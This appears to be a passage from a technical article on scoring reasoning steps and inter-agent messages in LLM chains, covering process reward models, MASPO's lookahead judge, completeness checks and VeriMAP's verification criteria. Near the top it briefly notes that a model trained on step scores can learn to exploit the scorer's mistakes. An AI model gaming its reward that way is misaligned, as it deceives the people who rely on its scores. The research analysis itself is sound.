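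The gains are now mainly of historical interest because they were measured in 2024 on Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Search guided by progress was more than 8% more accurate than choosing among complete solutions with an outcome reward model, and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient. In reinforcement learning, accuracy rose by more than 6%, and training needed a fifth to a sixth as many samples. Earlier process reward models with automatic labels had improved on outcome reward models by only 1 to 2%, so this was good evidence that the definition of a step's score matters, but it was not evidence that the score detects errors. For example, with the base model itself as prover, the false first step in the car problem would get a progress score of 0.85 − 0.25 = +0.60, and the true restatement would get zero.

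### Step scores that depend on the outcome

*VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained on step scores can learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes. In *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) describe a typical case. The problem is to find the maximum of a ratio of four positive numbers. The solution assumes that all four are equal and gets 3/4, but the right answer is about 0.81. A process reward model still gives the solution 0.736 out of 1 because its steps are orderly and plausible.

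Their method, PROGRS, uses step scores mainly to compare wrong solutions with one another. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program checks the final answers. Each solution $i$ has a process score $S_i$, which summarises its step scores. The method adjusts that score and adds it to the advantage that the solution earns from its final answer:

$$\tilde S_i = \begin{cases} S_i & \text{if the answer is right} \\ S_i - \bar S_{\text{wrong}} & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases} \qquad A_i = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + \lambda \tilde S_i$$

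$\bar S_{\text{wrong}}$ is the average score of the wrong solutions to the same problem. In the example it is 0.643, so the bonus shrinks from 0.736 to 0.093. Wrong solutions get no bonus on average, but the better ones still rank above the worse ones. This is most useful when every attempt fails, since the final answers then provide no signal.

With a base model of 1.5 billion parameters, PROGRS reached 74.9% on a standard set of 500 competition problems, while training on final answers alone reached 69.7% with twice as many solutions per problem. Without the subtraction, accuracy fell to 67.8%, so using raw step scores was worse than training on final answers alone. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues say the subtraction only reduces noise and leaves the average training update unchanged. That would be true if the average covered all the solutions, but it covers only the wrong ones, so subtracting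 it also removes a reward for being wrong. This probably explains much of the gain. Results with a larger base model were mixed. PROGRS scored 81.5% against 77.3% on the same 500 problems, but 57.0% against 66.0% on a set from the AMC, an American school competition.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, use outcomes to learn about correctness. They start from the rule that a solution is wrong if and only if at least one of its steps is wrong. Their model reads a solution and estimates, after each step $t$, the probability $p_t$ that an error has already occurred. It then combines these estimates into one prediction for the whole solution:

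$$\hat p = \sum_t w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

Here $\alpha$ controls how strongly the most suspicious points dominate. Training compares $\hat p$ with the result of checking the final answer, and requires neither step labels nor continuations. The weighted sum forces every step to count a little. Taking the largest $p_t$ would follow the rule more literally, but the model then learned to judge only the complete solution, which contains everything it needs to predict the outcome, and gave meaningless estimates for the earlier steps.

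Jia and colleagues trained on Math-Shepherd's solutions but discarded the continuation labels, though they used one set of step-labelled problems to choose $\alpha$. Their model had an F1 of 40.2 for finding the first error, compared with 27.8 for the same base model trained with the continuation labels. Zhang and colleagues obtained 56.5 with the same base model and human labels. Part of the gap comes from solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, which break the rule. In a separate test, human labels determined whether each training solution contained any error, and the method performed nearly as well as a model trained on labels for individual steps. Reliable labels for whole solutions therefore seem to be nearly enough to train a model to locate errors.

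### What changes when the reader is another agent

Both definitions apply to a message in a chain as well as to a step. Hard labels also have the same problem, since a poor message looks good if the evaluator runs enough continuations. The main difference is who reads the output. In a single solution, the model that writes a step usually also reads it, with the same prompt and the whole problem in view. In a chain, the message goes to another agent that has its own prompt and skills, and often less information.

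This makes omissions more harmful. If one model both wrote and carried out plan A in the delivery firm's example, leaving out the number of trips would not matter, because the model could still read the trip log, which the separate solver cannot.

Repairs also weaken the link between errors and outcomes. Jia and colleagues' rule works in mathematics because a wrong step usually ruins the answer. In chains like Barrak's, where later agents often repair the planner's wrong answers, training by that rule would treat the repaired mistakes as correct. Some messages also have no clear standard of correctness. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that researchers extending process reward models to agents have to estimate an action's quality from eventual outcomes, because its correctness is not clear-cut.

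A developer training a single model can choose the prover freely, but in a chain the later agents are part of what the evaluator wants to measure, so replacing them changes the result. Suppose the firm's checker could read the trip log and always recomputed the cost correctly. Both plans would then have an advantage of zero, which accurately measures their effect but gives the planner nothing to learn from. Running the continuations with a weaker checker would make the plans' advantages differ again, but the planner would then learn to write for a checker that isn't in the chain.

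## How does lookahead evaluation with a judge work, and how much does it add?

Labelling steps with continuations requires a reference answer to check how each continuation ended, but a judge can compare two outputs without one. Wang and colleagues use a judge in MASPO, their method for improving agents' prompts, to compare an agent's own outputs, the next agent's outputs and the final answers. They also ran a version that compares only the agent's own outputs, which gives some idea of how much looking ahead adds.

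### Choosing prompts by comparing outputs

MASPO extends SPO, a method for single models that Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization*. In SPO, a language model acting as the optimiser reads the best prompt so far and some outputs from it, then writes a revised prompt. The model under test answers three questions with the revised prompt. A judge picks whichever answers, new or old, better meet the task's requirements, and SPO keeps the revised prompt only if the new answers win. The judge makes this comparison four times in randomised form to reduce bias. One iteration takes eight model calls: one to write the prompt, three to answer the questions and four to judge.

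Prompts from SPO scored 66.9 on average across five benchmarks. Xiang and colleagues compared SPO with five optimisers that check outputs against reference answers. The best of these scored 66.6 and cost 30 times as much to run. For a single model, then, a judge's comparisons can replace reference answers.

A developer can also run SPO on each agent of a chain separately, but the judge then sees only that agent's output. It will therefore choose a planner prompt that produces tidier plans, even if those plans are less useful to the solver.

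### One round of MASPO

MASPO changes one agent's prompt at a time and leaves the other prompts alone. Each change takes four steps:

1. MASPO draws ten questions from a pool of 50, none of which comes with an answer, and runs the chain on them with the current prompts.
2. An optimiser reads what the agent received and wrote on some of these questions, and writes new prompts for that agent.
3. The chain answers the same ten questions with each new prompt.
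4. For each question, a judge compares the old run with the new one in three places: the agent's own output, the next agent's output and the final answer.

A comparison counts as 1 if the judge prefers the output from the new prompt and as 0 if it prefers the old one. The score for one question is

$$s = 0.4\,w_{\text{own}} + 0.4\,w_{\text{next}} + 0.2\,w_{\text{final}}$$

where the three $w$ terms are the results of the comparisons. If the agent sends its message to several others, $w_{\text{next}}$ is the share of them that produced a better output. The prompt's score is the average of $s$ over the ten questions.

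In an invented example with three questions, MASPO is testing a new prompt for the first agent in a chain. That agent solves a problem, the second reviews the solution, and others follow.

- **Question 1.** The old solution was wrong and the new one is right. The review and the final answer improve too.
- **Question 2.** The new solution reads better but leaves out a calculation. The reviewer can't check the missing step and lets an error through, so both the review and the final answer are worse than before.
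- **Question 3.** The new solution contains an obvious slip, so the judge prefers the old one. But the reviewer corrects the slip at once, whereas it had missed a subtler error in the old solution.

| | Own output | Next agent's output | Final answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Question 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Question 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

The new prompt scores 0.67 on average. A judge who saw only the first agent's outputs would give it 1, 1 and 0 on the three questions, rating it higher on question 2 than on question 3. MASPO reverses that order because the two later comparisons together outweigh the local one.

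This score counts wins without measuring their size, so a slightly clearer review counts as much as one that turns a wrong final answer into a right one. It does not estimate the chance of success. Looking at the next agent takes only one more call to the judge per question, because the chain already has to run to the end to compare final answers.

### Learning from local wins that don't carry over

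Question 2 is a case of what Wang and colleagues call local-global misalignment, where an agent does its own job well but fails to help the others. MASPO stores these cases and includes up to three of them among the examples that the optimiser reads before it writes the next prompts.

Wang and colleagues report that the share of misalignment cases falls as optimisation goes on. The agents may be coordinating better. But a case has to start with a local win, so the share could also fall because new prompts win locally less often as the prompts improve. The judge also produces some cases by chance. If all three verdicts were coin flips, the new output would win locally half the time, and in three quarters of those cases it would lose at least one of the two later verdicts. Then 37.5% of questions would count as misalignment cases even if the old and new prompts were equally good.

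Without the misalignment cases, average accuracy over six benchmarks fell from 70.39% to 69.68%. The whole loss came from GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. On the other five, accuracy rose slightly, from 72.8% to 73.1%.

### Updating the agents in turn

MASPO optimises the agents in the order they write. On each of three passes through the chain, it generates three rounds of new prompts for one agent before moving to the next. Fully optimising the first agent before starting on the others would fit its prompt to later agents whose prompts are about to change. With a single pass and the same total number of iterations, average accuracy was 68.19%.

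For each agent, MASPO keeps the two best prompts found so far and has the optimiser write two variants of each. A variant's total is its own score plus the total of the prompt it came from. These totals go out of date because, by the time MASPO returns to an agent, the earlier agents have new prompts and send it different messages from those used when its prompts were scored. Wang and colleagues found a top-1 overlap of only 0.63 between rounds, which means the leading prompt stayed in the lead about 63% of the time.

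MASPO therefore discards the old totals at the start of each pass. It compares every stored prompt with the one in use and subtracts 0.5 from the result, so a prompt that loses more often than it wins gets a negative score. Without this refresh, average accuracy fell to 68.53%.

The 0.63 is hard to interpret, though, because it combines outdated scores with ordinary noise. With two stored prompts, a random reshuffle would leave the same one in the lead half the time. Two prompts of similar quality could easily swap places on a new sample of ten questions, even if no other agent had changed.

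The refresh may also help because it is the only point at which a prompt can fall in the ranking for being worse than the one in use. As Wang and colleagues write the formula, a new prompt's score is never negative, so its total is never lower than that of the prompt it came from. Even a variant that wins only one comparison in ten ranks above its parent, though competition between variants limits the damage.

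### Results on six benchmarks

The main experiments used a chain of four agents. A predictor solved the problem, a reflector criticised the solution and gave its own answer, a second predictor solved the problem again after seeing that criticism, and a second reflector gave the final answer. All four ran on Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, was both the optimiser and the judge. Three benchmarks tested mathematics, two tested Python programming and one (GPQA) tested science.

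| Version | Average of all six | GPQA | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain with its original prompts | 65.31% | 47.73% | 68.8% |
| SPO on each agent separately | 66.56% | 49.52% | 70.0% |
| SPO with as many optimisation steps as MASPO | 67.79% | 50.51% | 71.2% |
| MASPO, comparing only the agent's own output | 67.77% | 51.01% | 71.1% |
| MASPO, full score | 70.39% | 58.08% | 72.8% |
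| MASPO, full score, Qwen3-8B as optimiser and judge | 67.70% | 48.48% | 71.5% |
| One agent instead of four, with MASPO's search | 68.87% | 51.02% | 72.4% |

The full score raised accuracy by 5.1 points over the original prompts. When the judge evaluated only the agent's own output, about half of that gain was lost, and accuracy fell on all six benchmarks. This local-only version also did no better than SPO with the same number of steps, which suggests that MASPO's more elaborate search adds little unless the judge also evaluates later outputs in the chain.

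In the last row, a single agent with an optimised prompt came within 1.5 points of the optimised four-agent chain, and within half a point on benchmarks other than GPQA. It used a quarter of the model calls per question.

Looking more than one agent ahead barely changed average accuracy, which was 70.39% with one step of lookahead, 70.42% with two and 70.41% with three. Wang and colleagues conclude that comparing final answers already captures the more distant effects. A chain of four agents also leaves little room for a difference, so a longer chain would be a better test. The third agent is one step from the final answer and the second is two steps from it, so only the first agent has an intermediate output two steps ahead that the judge would not otherwise see.

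Some of the optimised prompts also make the agents less dependent on one another. In the prompts for one mathematics benchmark, the second predictor must treat earlier messages as "high-level guidance only" and derive the solution itself, and the first reflector must solve the problem from first principles before criticising anything. These instructions protect the chain from bad messages but do not improve the messages. They also weaken the effect that lookahead is supposed to measure, because a later agent that ignores a message will produce much the same output whatever it contains.

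### What the judge means by a better local output

The local-only version also scores a message partly by its likely effect on the rest of the chain, so the drop from 70.39% to 67.77% doesn't isolate the difference between scoring local correctness and scoring effect. Wang and colleagues use the same judge prompt for the agent's own output and for the next agent's output. For mathematics, the prompt has the judge pick the output that gives the chain a better chance of ending in a correct answer, favoring accurate reasoning and enough detail for later agents to check or build on. For science questions, the judge should also prefer a complete output to a truncated one. For programming, it should choose the better starting point for the agent that will fix the code.

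The judge in the local-only version is therefore already predicting usefulness from the text. The full version also gives the judge evidence of what the later agents did. The difference between the two versions measures how much running the chain adds to a strong model's prediction.

A judge with this prompt might well reject the delivery firm's plan A, although every statement in it is true. The experiment does not include a judge that checks only truth and validity. SPO's judge comes closer to that, since it picks the output that better meets the requirements. With the same number of optimisation steps, SPO scored almost exactly the same as MASPO's local-only version, so asking the judge to predict usefulness may have added nothing here, although the two methods also search differently.

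The chain also makes it hard to tell correctness and usefulness apart. Every agent sees the question and writes a full answer, so later agents only have to preserve a correct one, as in Barrak's chain. The two standards would give different scores more often in a chain where agents hold different information or do different parts of the work.

### How much depends on GPQA

GPQA accounts for about 45% of the gap between the full score and the local-only version. Accuracy on GPQA rose by 7.1 points, or 14 of the 198 questions, compared with an average of 1.7 points on the other five benchmarks. A single accuracy figure on 198 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so some of the GPQA gain could be due to chance.

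Wang and colleagues also tried eleven combinations of the three weights. The table below lists them in order of average accuracy, followed by the local-only version for comparison.

| Own output | Next agent | Final answer | Average of all six | Average without GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 70.39% | 72.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 70.02% | 73.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 69.97% | 73.5% |
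| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 69.73% | 73.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 69.54% | 72.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 69.46% | 73.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 68.97% | 72.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 68.90% | 72.7% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 68.64% | 72.3% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 68.47% | 71.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 68.25% | 71.7% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 67.77% | 71.1% |

All eleven combinations beat the local-only version, whether or not GPQA is included, which is stronger evidence for looking downstream than any single result. The size of the benefit is less certain. The combinations average 69.30%, 1.5 points above the local-only version, and the best is 2.6 points above it. The best of eleven noisy results is usually partly lucky, so 1.5 points is the safer estimate. When GPQA is excluded, the chosen weights rank only fifth.

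Comparing the next agent's outputs seems to matter. The three combinations that give this comparison a weight of only 0.2 are the three worst outside GPQA. If the weights made no difference, those three would fill the bottom three places 1 time in 165, but the pattern was spotted after the fact, so it is weaker evidence than that number suggests.

However, all eleven weightings in the grid give the next agent some weight. None uses only the agent's own output and the final answer (at 0.6 and 0.4, for example), so the grid can't show whether judging the next agent adds anything beyond judging the final answer.

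### Why the final answer gets the smallest weight

Wang and colleagues give the final answer the least weight, even though the goal is to get it right. They explain that, because of the credit assignment problem, the final outcome is too sparse and noisy a signal for an agent in the middle of a chain. The nearer comparisons give that agent dense, immediate feedback.

Alternatively, the final answer may be a good signal that the judge evaluates poorly. The judge has no reference answer and must choose A or B even when the two answers are equivalent. On one mathematics benchmark, the original chain was right on 75% of questions, so most comparisons there probably involve two right answers. When the answers are equivalent, the judge's instructions are to prefer clearer reasoning in mathematics and more concise code in programming, neither of which affects whether the answer is correct.

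Random choices between equivalent answers can hide a real improvement. Suppose a new prompt corrects one final answer out of ten and leaves the other nine equivalent. The judge picks the corrected answer and chooses at random for the other nine. The new prompt then wins more than half of the ten comparisons only 50% of the time, and loses more than half about 25% of the time. A program that checked each answer against a reference answer would record one improvement and nine ties.

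Both explanations predict that a judge's verdict on the final answer deserves little weight. If a program checked the final answers instead, the best weight for the outcome should rise if the judge is the problem, but stay low if the outcome provides too little information about a single agent.

The grid only weakly supports a low weight on the final answer. The two combinations with a weight of 0.2 average 70.2% accuracy. The others average 69.0% at a weight of 0.3, 69.1% at 0.4 and 69.2% at 0.5, so accuracy does not keep falling as the weight increases. The final answer also has more influence on the third agent's score than its nominal weight suggests. It is also that agent's next output, so it accounts for 0.6 of the score.

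### A strong judge may act as an answer key

MASPO needs no reference answers, but in the main experiments its judge could often work out the answer itself. When Wang and colleagues ran the same chain with the original prompts, it scored 84.93% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 65.31% on Qwen3-8B. The difference was largest on GPQA (83.33% versus 47.73%), where the full score also gained most over the local-only version. A judge that knows the right answer can tell which of two later outputs is closer to it.

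With Qwen3-8B as its own optimiser and judge, MASPO still improved on the original prompts, but by 2.4 points instead of 5.1. The weaker model also wrote the new prompts, so this result doesn't show how much a strong judge matters. Replacing only the judge would show which of the two roles needs the stronger model.

Whatever the strong judge contributed to them, the prompts that MASPO optimised with Qwen3-8B also helped much stronger models. Wang and colleagues gave the prompts unchanged to four other models, and average accuracy rose by 4.1 points for DeepSeek-V3, 2.8 for GLM-4.6, and 2.2 for both Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

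### Smaller gains with newer models

In October 2026 a team from the same group published UniMASO, which chooses a model for each agent as well as a prompt. Cai, Xian and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model*, keep MASPO's three comparisons and its weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, without testing other weights. They change two details that bear on the problems above. The judge gets a separate prompt for the agent's own output, which has it choose the better response given the agent's role. And a candidate has to beat a neutral score of one half, after an adjustment for cost, before the search takes it further:

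$$u \cdot c^{-0.2} > 0.5$$

Here $u$ is the candidate's score from the three comparisons, and $c$ is the cost of running the system with the candidate divided by the cost without it. A candidate that scores 0.54 but raises the cost by 50% gets an adjusted score of 0.498 and fails, while one that scores 0.48 but cuts the cost by 30% gets 0.515 and passes.

UniMASO averaged 70.40 on five benchmarks at 15% of the running cost of the best single-model system, which scored 69.79. Most of that saving comes from giving cheaper models to some agents, so it isn't evidence about lookahead. But Cai and colleagues also ran SPO and MASPO on the same system with five newer models, which makes a useful second test of MASPO:

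| Model for all agents | Original prompts | SPO | MASPO | MASPO's lead over SPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 58.80 | 60.03 | 60.36 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.43 | 63.54 | 64.00 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 66.80 | 66.33 | 68.17 | 1.84 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.41 | 67.72 | 67.97 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68.17 | 69.31 | 69.79 | 0.48 |

MASPO's lead over SPO is consistent but small. Across the 25 pairs of model and benchmark, it won 20, tied 2 and lost 3. In the original experiments it had led by 3.8 points in the four-agent chain, and by 8.6 points on GPQA. In these comparisons its lead on GPQA was never more than 1.5 points. The 50 questions used for optimisation came from the test sets, without their answers, but this probably matters little. When Cai and colleagues optimised UniMASO on one mathematics benchmark and tested it on another, accuracy stayed within 1.2 points of that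 under the usual procedure.

The layout probably explains part of the difference. In this test, three specialists work on each question in parallel and a fourth agent combines their results. Each specialist's next agent is therefore also the last one, so the judge compares the same text twice and can't measure a separate intermediate effect. A weak message also does less harm when the fourth agent receives two others. Wang and colleagues had similarly found that MASPO's lead over SPO shrank to 2.0 points in a layout where one agent merges the answers of parallel agents.

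Another reason could be that the judge has less of an advantage over the newer models, since even the weakest of them scored 67% on GPQA with its original prompts. But if that were the main cause, MASPO's lead should be largest for the weakest model, and it is largest for the middle one.

*MAS-PromptBench* (Bai and Shi, 2026) tested an optimiser that improves one agent at a time using the result of the whole run and the agent's own record, without judging the next agent's output. The effect ranged from a gain of 24 points to a loss of 16, depending on the task and the layout. In a controlled comparison across nine tasks, sequential chains gained only 0.5 points on average, compared with 4.2 for a single agent. The study did not test MASPO, and many of its test sets seem to have had 100 questions or fewer, so individual results are imprecise. Still, the averages suggest that feedback from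 the final result alone is a weak guide to improving a chain's prompts.

In Bai and Shi's study, reasoning tasks gained less than programming or tool use. They suggest that programs and tool calls have a definite form that the next agent can use directly, while improvements to a line of reasoning often get lost or overwritten before the final answer. Their results with different message formats fit this explanation. Optimising the prompts added an average of 1.6 points when agents wrote free text, and 4.3 points when they had to fill in fixed fields for their status, evidence, confidence and next action. However, the chains with fixed fields started from lower accuracy and still finished slightly behind those with free text, at 22.1% against 22.8%.

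## Why check whether an output is complete before judging its content?

A judge can compare the reasoning in two messages only if both contain it. When a limit stops one agent before it reaches a conclusion, the judge has to compare a finished message with an unfinished one. Under MASPO's instructions for science questions, the judge decides such cases on completeness before considering the reasoning.

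### What cuts a message short

Developers cap the number of tokens a model may write in one reply. A model that reaches the cap stops, even in the middle of an equation. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models 10,240 tokens per reply, whether they solved two mathematics problems together or separately, so the joint reply had half as many tokens per problem.

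A model can also run out of room in its context window, the most text it can handle at once. The input and reply share this window, so a long input leaves less room for the reply. Some systems trim the input instead, so the next agent may receive only part of a message that was complete when written. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues shortened the reasoning from the first problem to fit the window.

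An agent that uses tools may also run out of turns. In *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Mitra and colleagues (2025) gave each agent 20 rounds to deliver a result and counted anything unfinished as a failure.

The conclusion usually comes last, so if a message is cut off, the next agent doesn't get it. Many chains also have agents put the answer between two tags so that a program can find it, and a cut removes those too. If the message is code, one unclosed bracket may prevent Python from running any of it.

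### Finished messages can also be incomplete

A message may end normally and still lack something the next agent needs, or have everything in a form that agent can't use. The delivery firm's chain could produce all three faults:

| Fault | Example | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated | The solver's text ends at "96 litres at 1.50 euros a litre costs" | Let the solver continue, or raise the limit |
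| Missing a required part | Plan A never gives the number of trips | Ask the planner for the missing figure |
| Wrong form | The solver writes "a hundred and forty-four" where a program expects a number | Convert the answer, or ask for it again |

The parts a message needs depend on the agent's role. In the tool-calling team that Cai and colleagues use, three agents analyse the request and a fourth writes the function call. The prompts forbid the first three from writing the call, so a check that required one in every message would reject their messages even when they had followed instructions.

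Requirements can also change as a developer improves the prompts. In MASPO's four-agent chain, the original prompt for science questions required the first agent to put its chosen letter in an answer tag. Wang and colleagues report an optimised prompt for that agent that no longer requires the tag, and accuracy with the new set of prompts was ten points higher. A check written for the old prompt could have rejected messages written under the new one.

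### Completeness in the judge's instructions

Wang and colleagues' judge follows a strict order when it compares intermediate messages on science questions:

1. If one output breaks off and the other doesn't, choose the one that is complete.
2. If both are complete, compare the facts and the logic.
3. Then consider whether the output gives the next agent clear intermediate conclusions.

For final answers to these questions, the judge also prefers complete outputs to truncated ones, but it first looks for a clear final answer. The mathematics prompts have no completeness rule. The prompt for intermediate code ranks correctness first, above a format that a program can easily extract.

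Cai and colleagues give their judge for intermediate messages a looser instruction. They list being "complete rather than truncated" first among five preferences, which also include accurate reasoning and enough detail for later agents, but they don't tell the judge to assess completeness before the others.

Neither team tests the completeness rule separately. The closest comparison is between MASPO's local-only version, whose judge had the rule, and SPO with the same number of optimisation steps. Their scores on GPQA differed by only one question.

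### A finished wrong answer against an unfinished right one

Suppose the delivery firm's solver receives a correct plan with every figure in it and writes two candidate messages:

- **Finished.** Five trips of 240 kilometres make 1,020 kilometres, which takes 81.6 litres. The answer is 122.40 euros.
- **Cut off.** Five trips of 240 kilometres make 1,200 kilometres, which takes 96 litres. At 1.50 euros a litre, this costs

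A judge that puts completeness first must choose the finished message, even if it notices that the distance is wrong. The careful checker fixes such an error with probability 0.75. If the checker can complete the one multiplication missing from the unfinished message with probability 0.95, judging completeness first lowers the chain's chance of success by 20 percentage points.

The rule has no downside if the solver is the last agent. A program looking for the answer would find a wrong one in the first message and none in the second, so both messages would fail.

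Checking completeness first can also help when the judge cannot tell whether the content is right. Suppose 60% of finished messages are right, and the next agent keeps every right answer and repairs 30% of the wrong ones. A finished message then leads to a right final answer with probability 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.72. If a cut-off message leads to one half the time, the finished message is the better choice. But if the judge can see that the finished message is wrong, its probability falls to 0.30 and the cut-off message becomes the better choice. Strictly ranking completeness above content prevents the judge from using that knowledge.

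Completeness should therefore be checked first when a program has to read the message, when the next agent lacks the information to finish it, or when the judge's scores are a poor measure of correctness. This order matters less when the next agent is capable and has access to the task. The rule is also more justified in MASPO, which chooses between prompts, than in a system that chooses between two messages during a run. A prompt that makes an agent overrun its limit on several of ten questions will probably keep doing so. During a run, the system can often let the solver finish its sentence.

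### Checks that need no judge

A judge has to infer from the text that something is missing, but the system that runs the model usually knows. Model providers commonly return a stop reason with each reply, which records whether the model ended the reply itself or reached the token limit. Other checks look at the message:

| Check | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stop reason | A reply that reached the limit | A reply that ends normally without a conclusion |
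| Schema, a list of required fields and their types | An absent field, or text where a number belongs | A wrong number in the right field |
| Parser, which tests whether code or data follows the rules of its language | An unclosed bracket or quotation mark | Valid code that does the wrong thing |
| Unit test, which runs code on an input with a known result | Wrong behaviour on that input | Wrong behaviour on other inputs |

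A Python function cut off just before its final return statement may still be valid Python. If so, it runs without raising an error but returns None, so only the stop reason or a test reveals the problem.

These checks would also catch both of the firm's bad plans. A schema that requires the number of trips would reject plan A, which omits it. Plan B has all its fields, but one line of code could catch the false 1,020 by multiplying trips by trip length and comparing the product with the stated total. Neither check requires a model call, but someone has to know in advance which fields the next agent needs and which relations between them must hold.

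### Letting the planner write the criteria

In VeriMAP, a system by Xu and colleagues, a planner divides a task into subtasks and specifies the named inputs and outputs of each one. The planner also writes pass criteria for every subtask, as short Python tests where possible and otherwise as instructions to a judge. The agent that carries out a subtask never sees the original task, so these criteria have to convey what the rest of the plan needs from that subtask. If an output fails any criterion, the agent gets the error message and tries again. After three failed attempts, the planner writes a new plan.

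One example was an equation with an unknown parameter $a$:

$$(1+a)x^4 + x^3 - (3a+2)x^2 - 4a = 0$$

The question was whether some value of $x$ is never a solution, whatever $a$ is. Solving for $a$ gives a fraction whose denominator is zero at $x = 2$ and $x = -2$, so both values look like answers. But at $x = -2$ the left side is zero for every $a$, so −2 is always a solution. A general judge given only the latest step accepted −2. VeriMAP's planner had passed the first step's result to the later step and written a Python test for it, and the test caught the mistake. The agent then corrected its answer.

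The main experiments used GPT-4.1 as the planner and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini for the subtasks. The comparison systems were a single GPT-4.1 agent, a planner with no checks, and a planner with a general judge that checked its agents' work. The last two columns below give the share of tasks with a wrong result that the checks passed.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Plan, no checks | Plan, general judge | VeriMAP | Wrong but passed, general judge | Wrong but passed, VeriMAP |
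|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG (news questions) | 68.4% | 67.0% | 77.6% | 78.2% | 18.8% | 21.2% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 90.2% | 78.9% | 89.0% | 93.9% | 13.5% | 2.1% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (programming) | 36.5% | 28.4% | 28.4% | 40.5% | 71.6% | 23.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91.8% | 57.2% | 87.0% | 93.6% | 12.8% | 6.4% |
| Olympiads (competition mathematics) | 40.8% | 21.4% | 29.0% | 41.2% | 65.4% | 55.4% |

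VeriMAP beat the general judge by 12 points on each of the two hardest benchmarks. It beat the single agent by only 0.4 points on Olympiads and 4 points (three of 74 tasks) on BigCodeBench-Hard. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the criteria, because the planner without checks passed raw text between agents instead of named fields.

The tests worked best on programs. On BigCodeBench-Hard, 59.5% of VeriMAP's results were wrong, and well under half of those wrong results passed the tests. On Olympiads, 58.8% were wrong, and nearly all of the wrong results passed. These figures seem to describe results after all retries, so they leave out errors that the tests caught and the agents then fixed. Even so, passing the tests was weak evidence that an Olympiads answer was right.

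Strict tests also reject good work. VeriMAP's criteria rejected correct programs on 21.6% of BigCodeBench-Hard tasks and 18.6% of HumanEval tasks, while the general judge almost never did. This happens partly because a program must pass every criterion. If each of 14 independent tests wrongly rejected 2% of correct programs, about a quarter of correct programs would fail at least one.

VeriMAP's performance depends a lot on the planner. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, it scored 64.6% on MultiHopRAG, compared with 79.0% for the general judge and 84.4% for Claude working alone. Nearly all the criteria for that benchmark were instructions to a judge, because few properties of a news answer are easy to test in code.

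### What acceptance guarantees

A check lets a system keep good work when a later step fails. Suppose a task has two parts, and a model solves each with probability 0.5. In four attempts at the whole task, the model solves both parts in the same attempt at least once with probability 1 − 0.75⁴ = 0.68. With a perfect check, the system could keep the first correct result for each part, and four attempts per part would solve the whole task with probability (1 − 0.5⁴)² = 0.88.

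Checks are sometimes wrong in practice, and Liu and colleagues work out how these errors affect a long chain. In the procedure they analyse, the system generates and checks results until one passes, then keeps it. If none passes within a fixed limit, the whole run stops.

More attempts make it more likely that a result passes the check, but they do not make the accepted results more reliable. Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time, and the check accepts 90% of right results and 20% of wrong ones. The check then accepts 62% of all results (54% right and 8% wrong), so about 13% of the accepted results are wrong. That share stays the same however many attempts the solver makes. Lowering it requires a better solver or a better check.

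For a chain of $n$ steps with at most $m$ attempts at each, Liu and colleagues prove that

$$P(\text{every accepted result is right}) \geq \left[(1-\rho^m)(1-\varepsilon)\right]^n$$

Here $\rho$ is the highest chance that the check rejects an attempt, and $\varepsilon$ is the highest share of errors among accepted results, both at steps where all earlier results are correct. The attempts at a step must also be independent, so a retry can't use feedback from a failed attempt, as it does in VeriMAP.

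In their example, a chain has 100 steps, with up to 12 attempts at each, a rejection rate of one half and an error share of 0.02%. It succeeds with probability above 0.956 and needs fewer than 200 attempts on average, out of a maximum of 1,200. If the error share is 1% instead, the guaranteed probability of success drops to 0.36, and unlimited attempts would raise it only to 0.37. Guaranteeing 95% reliability requires an error share below 1.7% for a chain of three steps and below about 0.05% for one of 100.

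These figures are for the worst case, in which no later agent repairs an accepted error. A chain like Barrak's, where later agents fixed about a quarter of the wrong answers they received, can tolerate more errors.

The system also has to check everything it passes on. Confirming an answer does not confirm the reasoning that comes with it, and a right answer may omit an assumption that the next step needs. Liu and colleagues tested what to carry forward from one mathematics problem to a second. Across four DeepSeek models, success on the second problem was 36.2% with nothing from the first, 57.2% with its answer, and 58.3% with its answer and reasoning. These results are not strong evidence for passing on answers alone, because the second problem never depended on the first. The prompts also gave different instructions, which could explain the 21-point gap between passing on nothing and passing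 on the answer.

### Length limits in training

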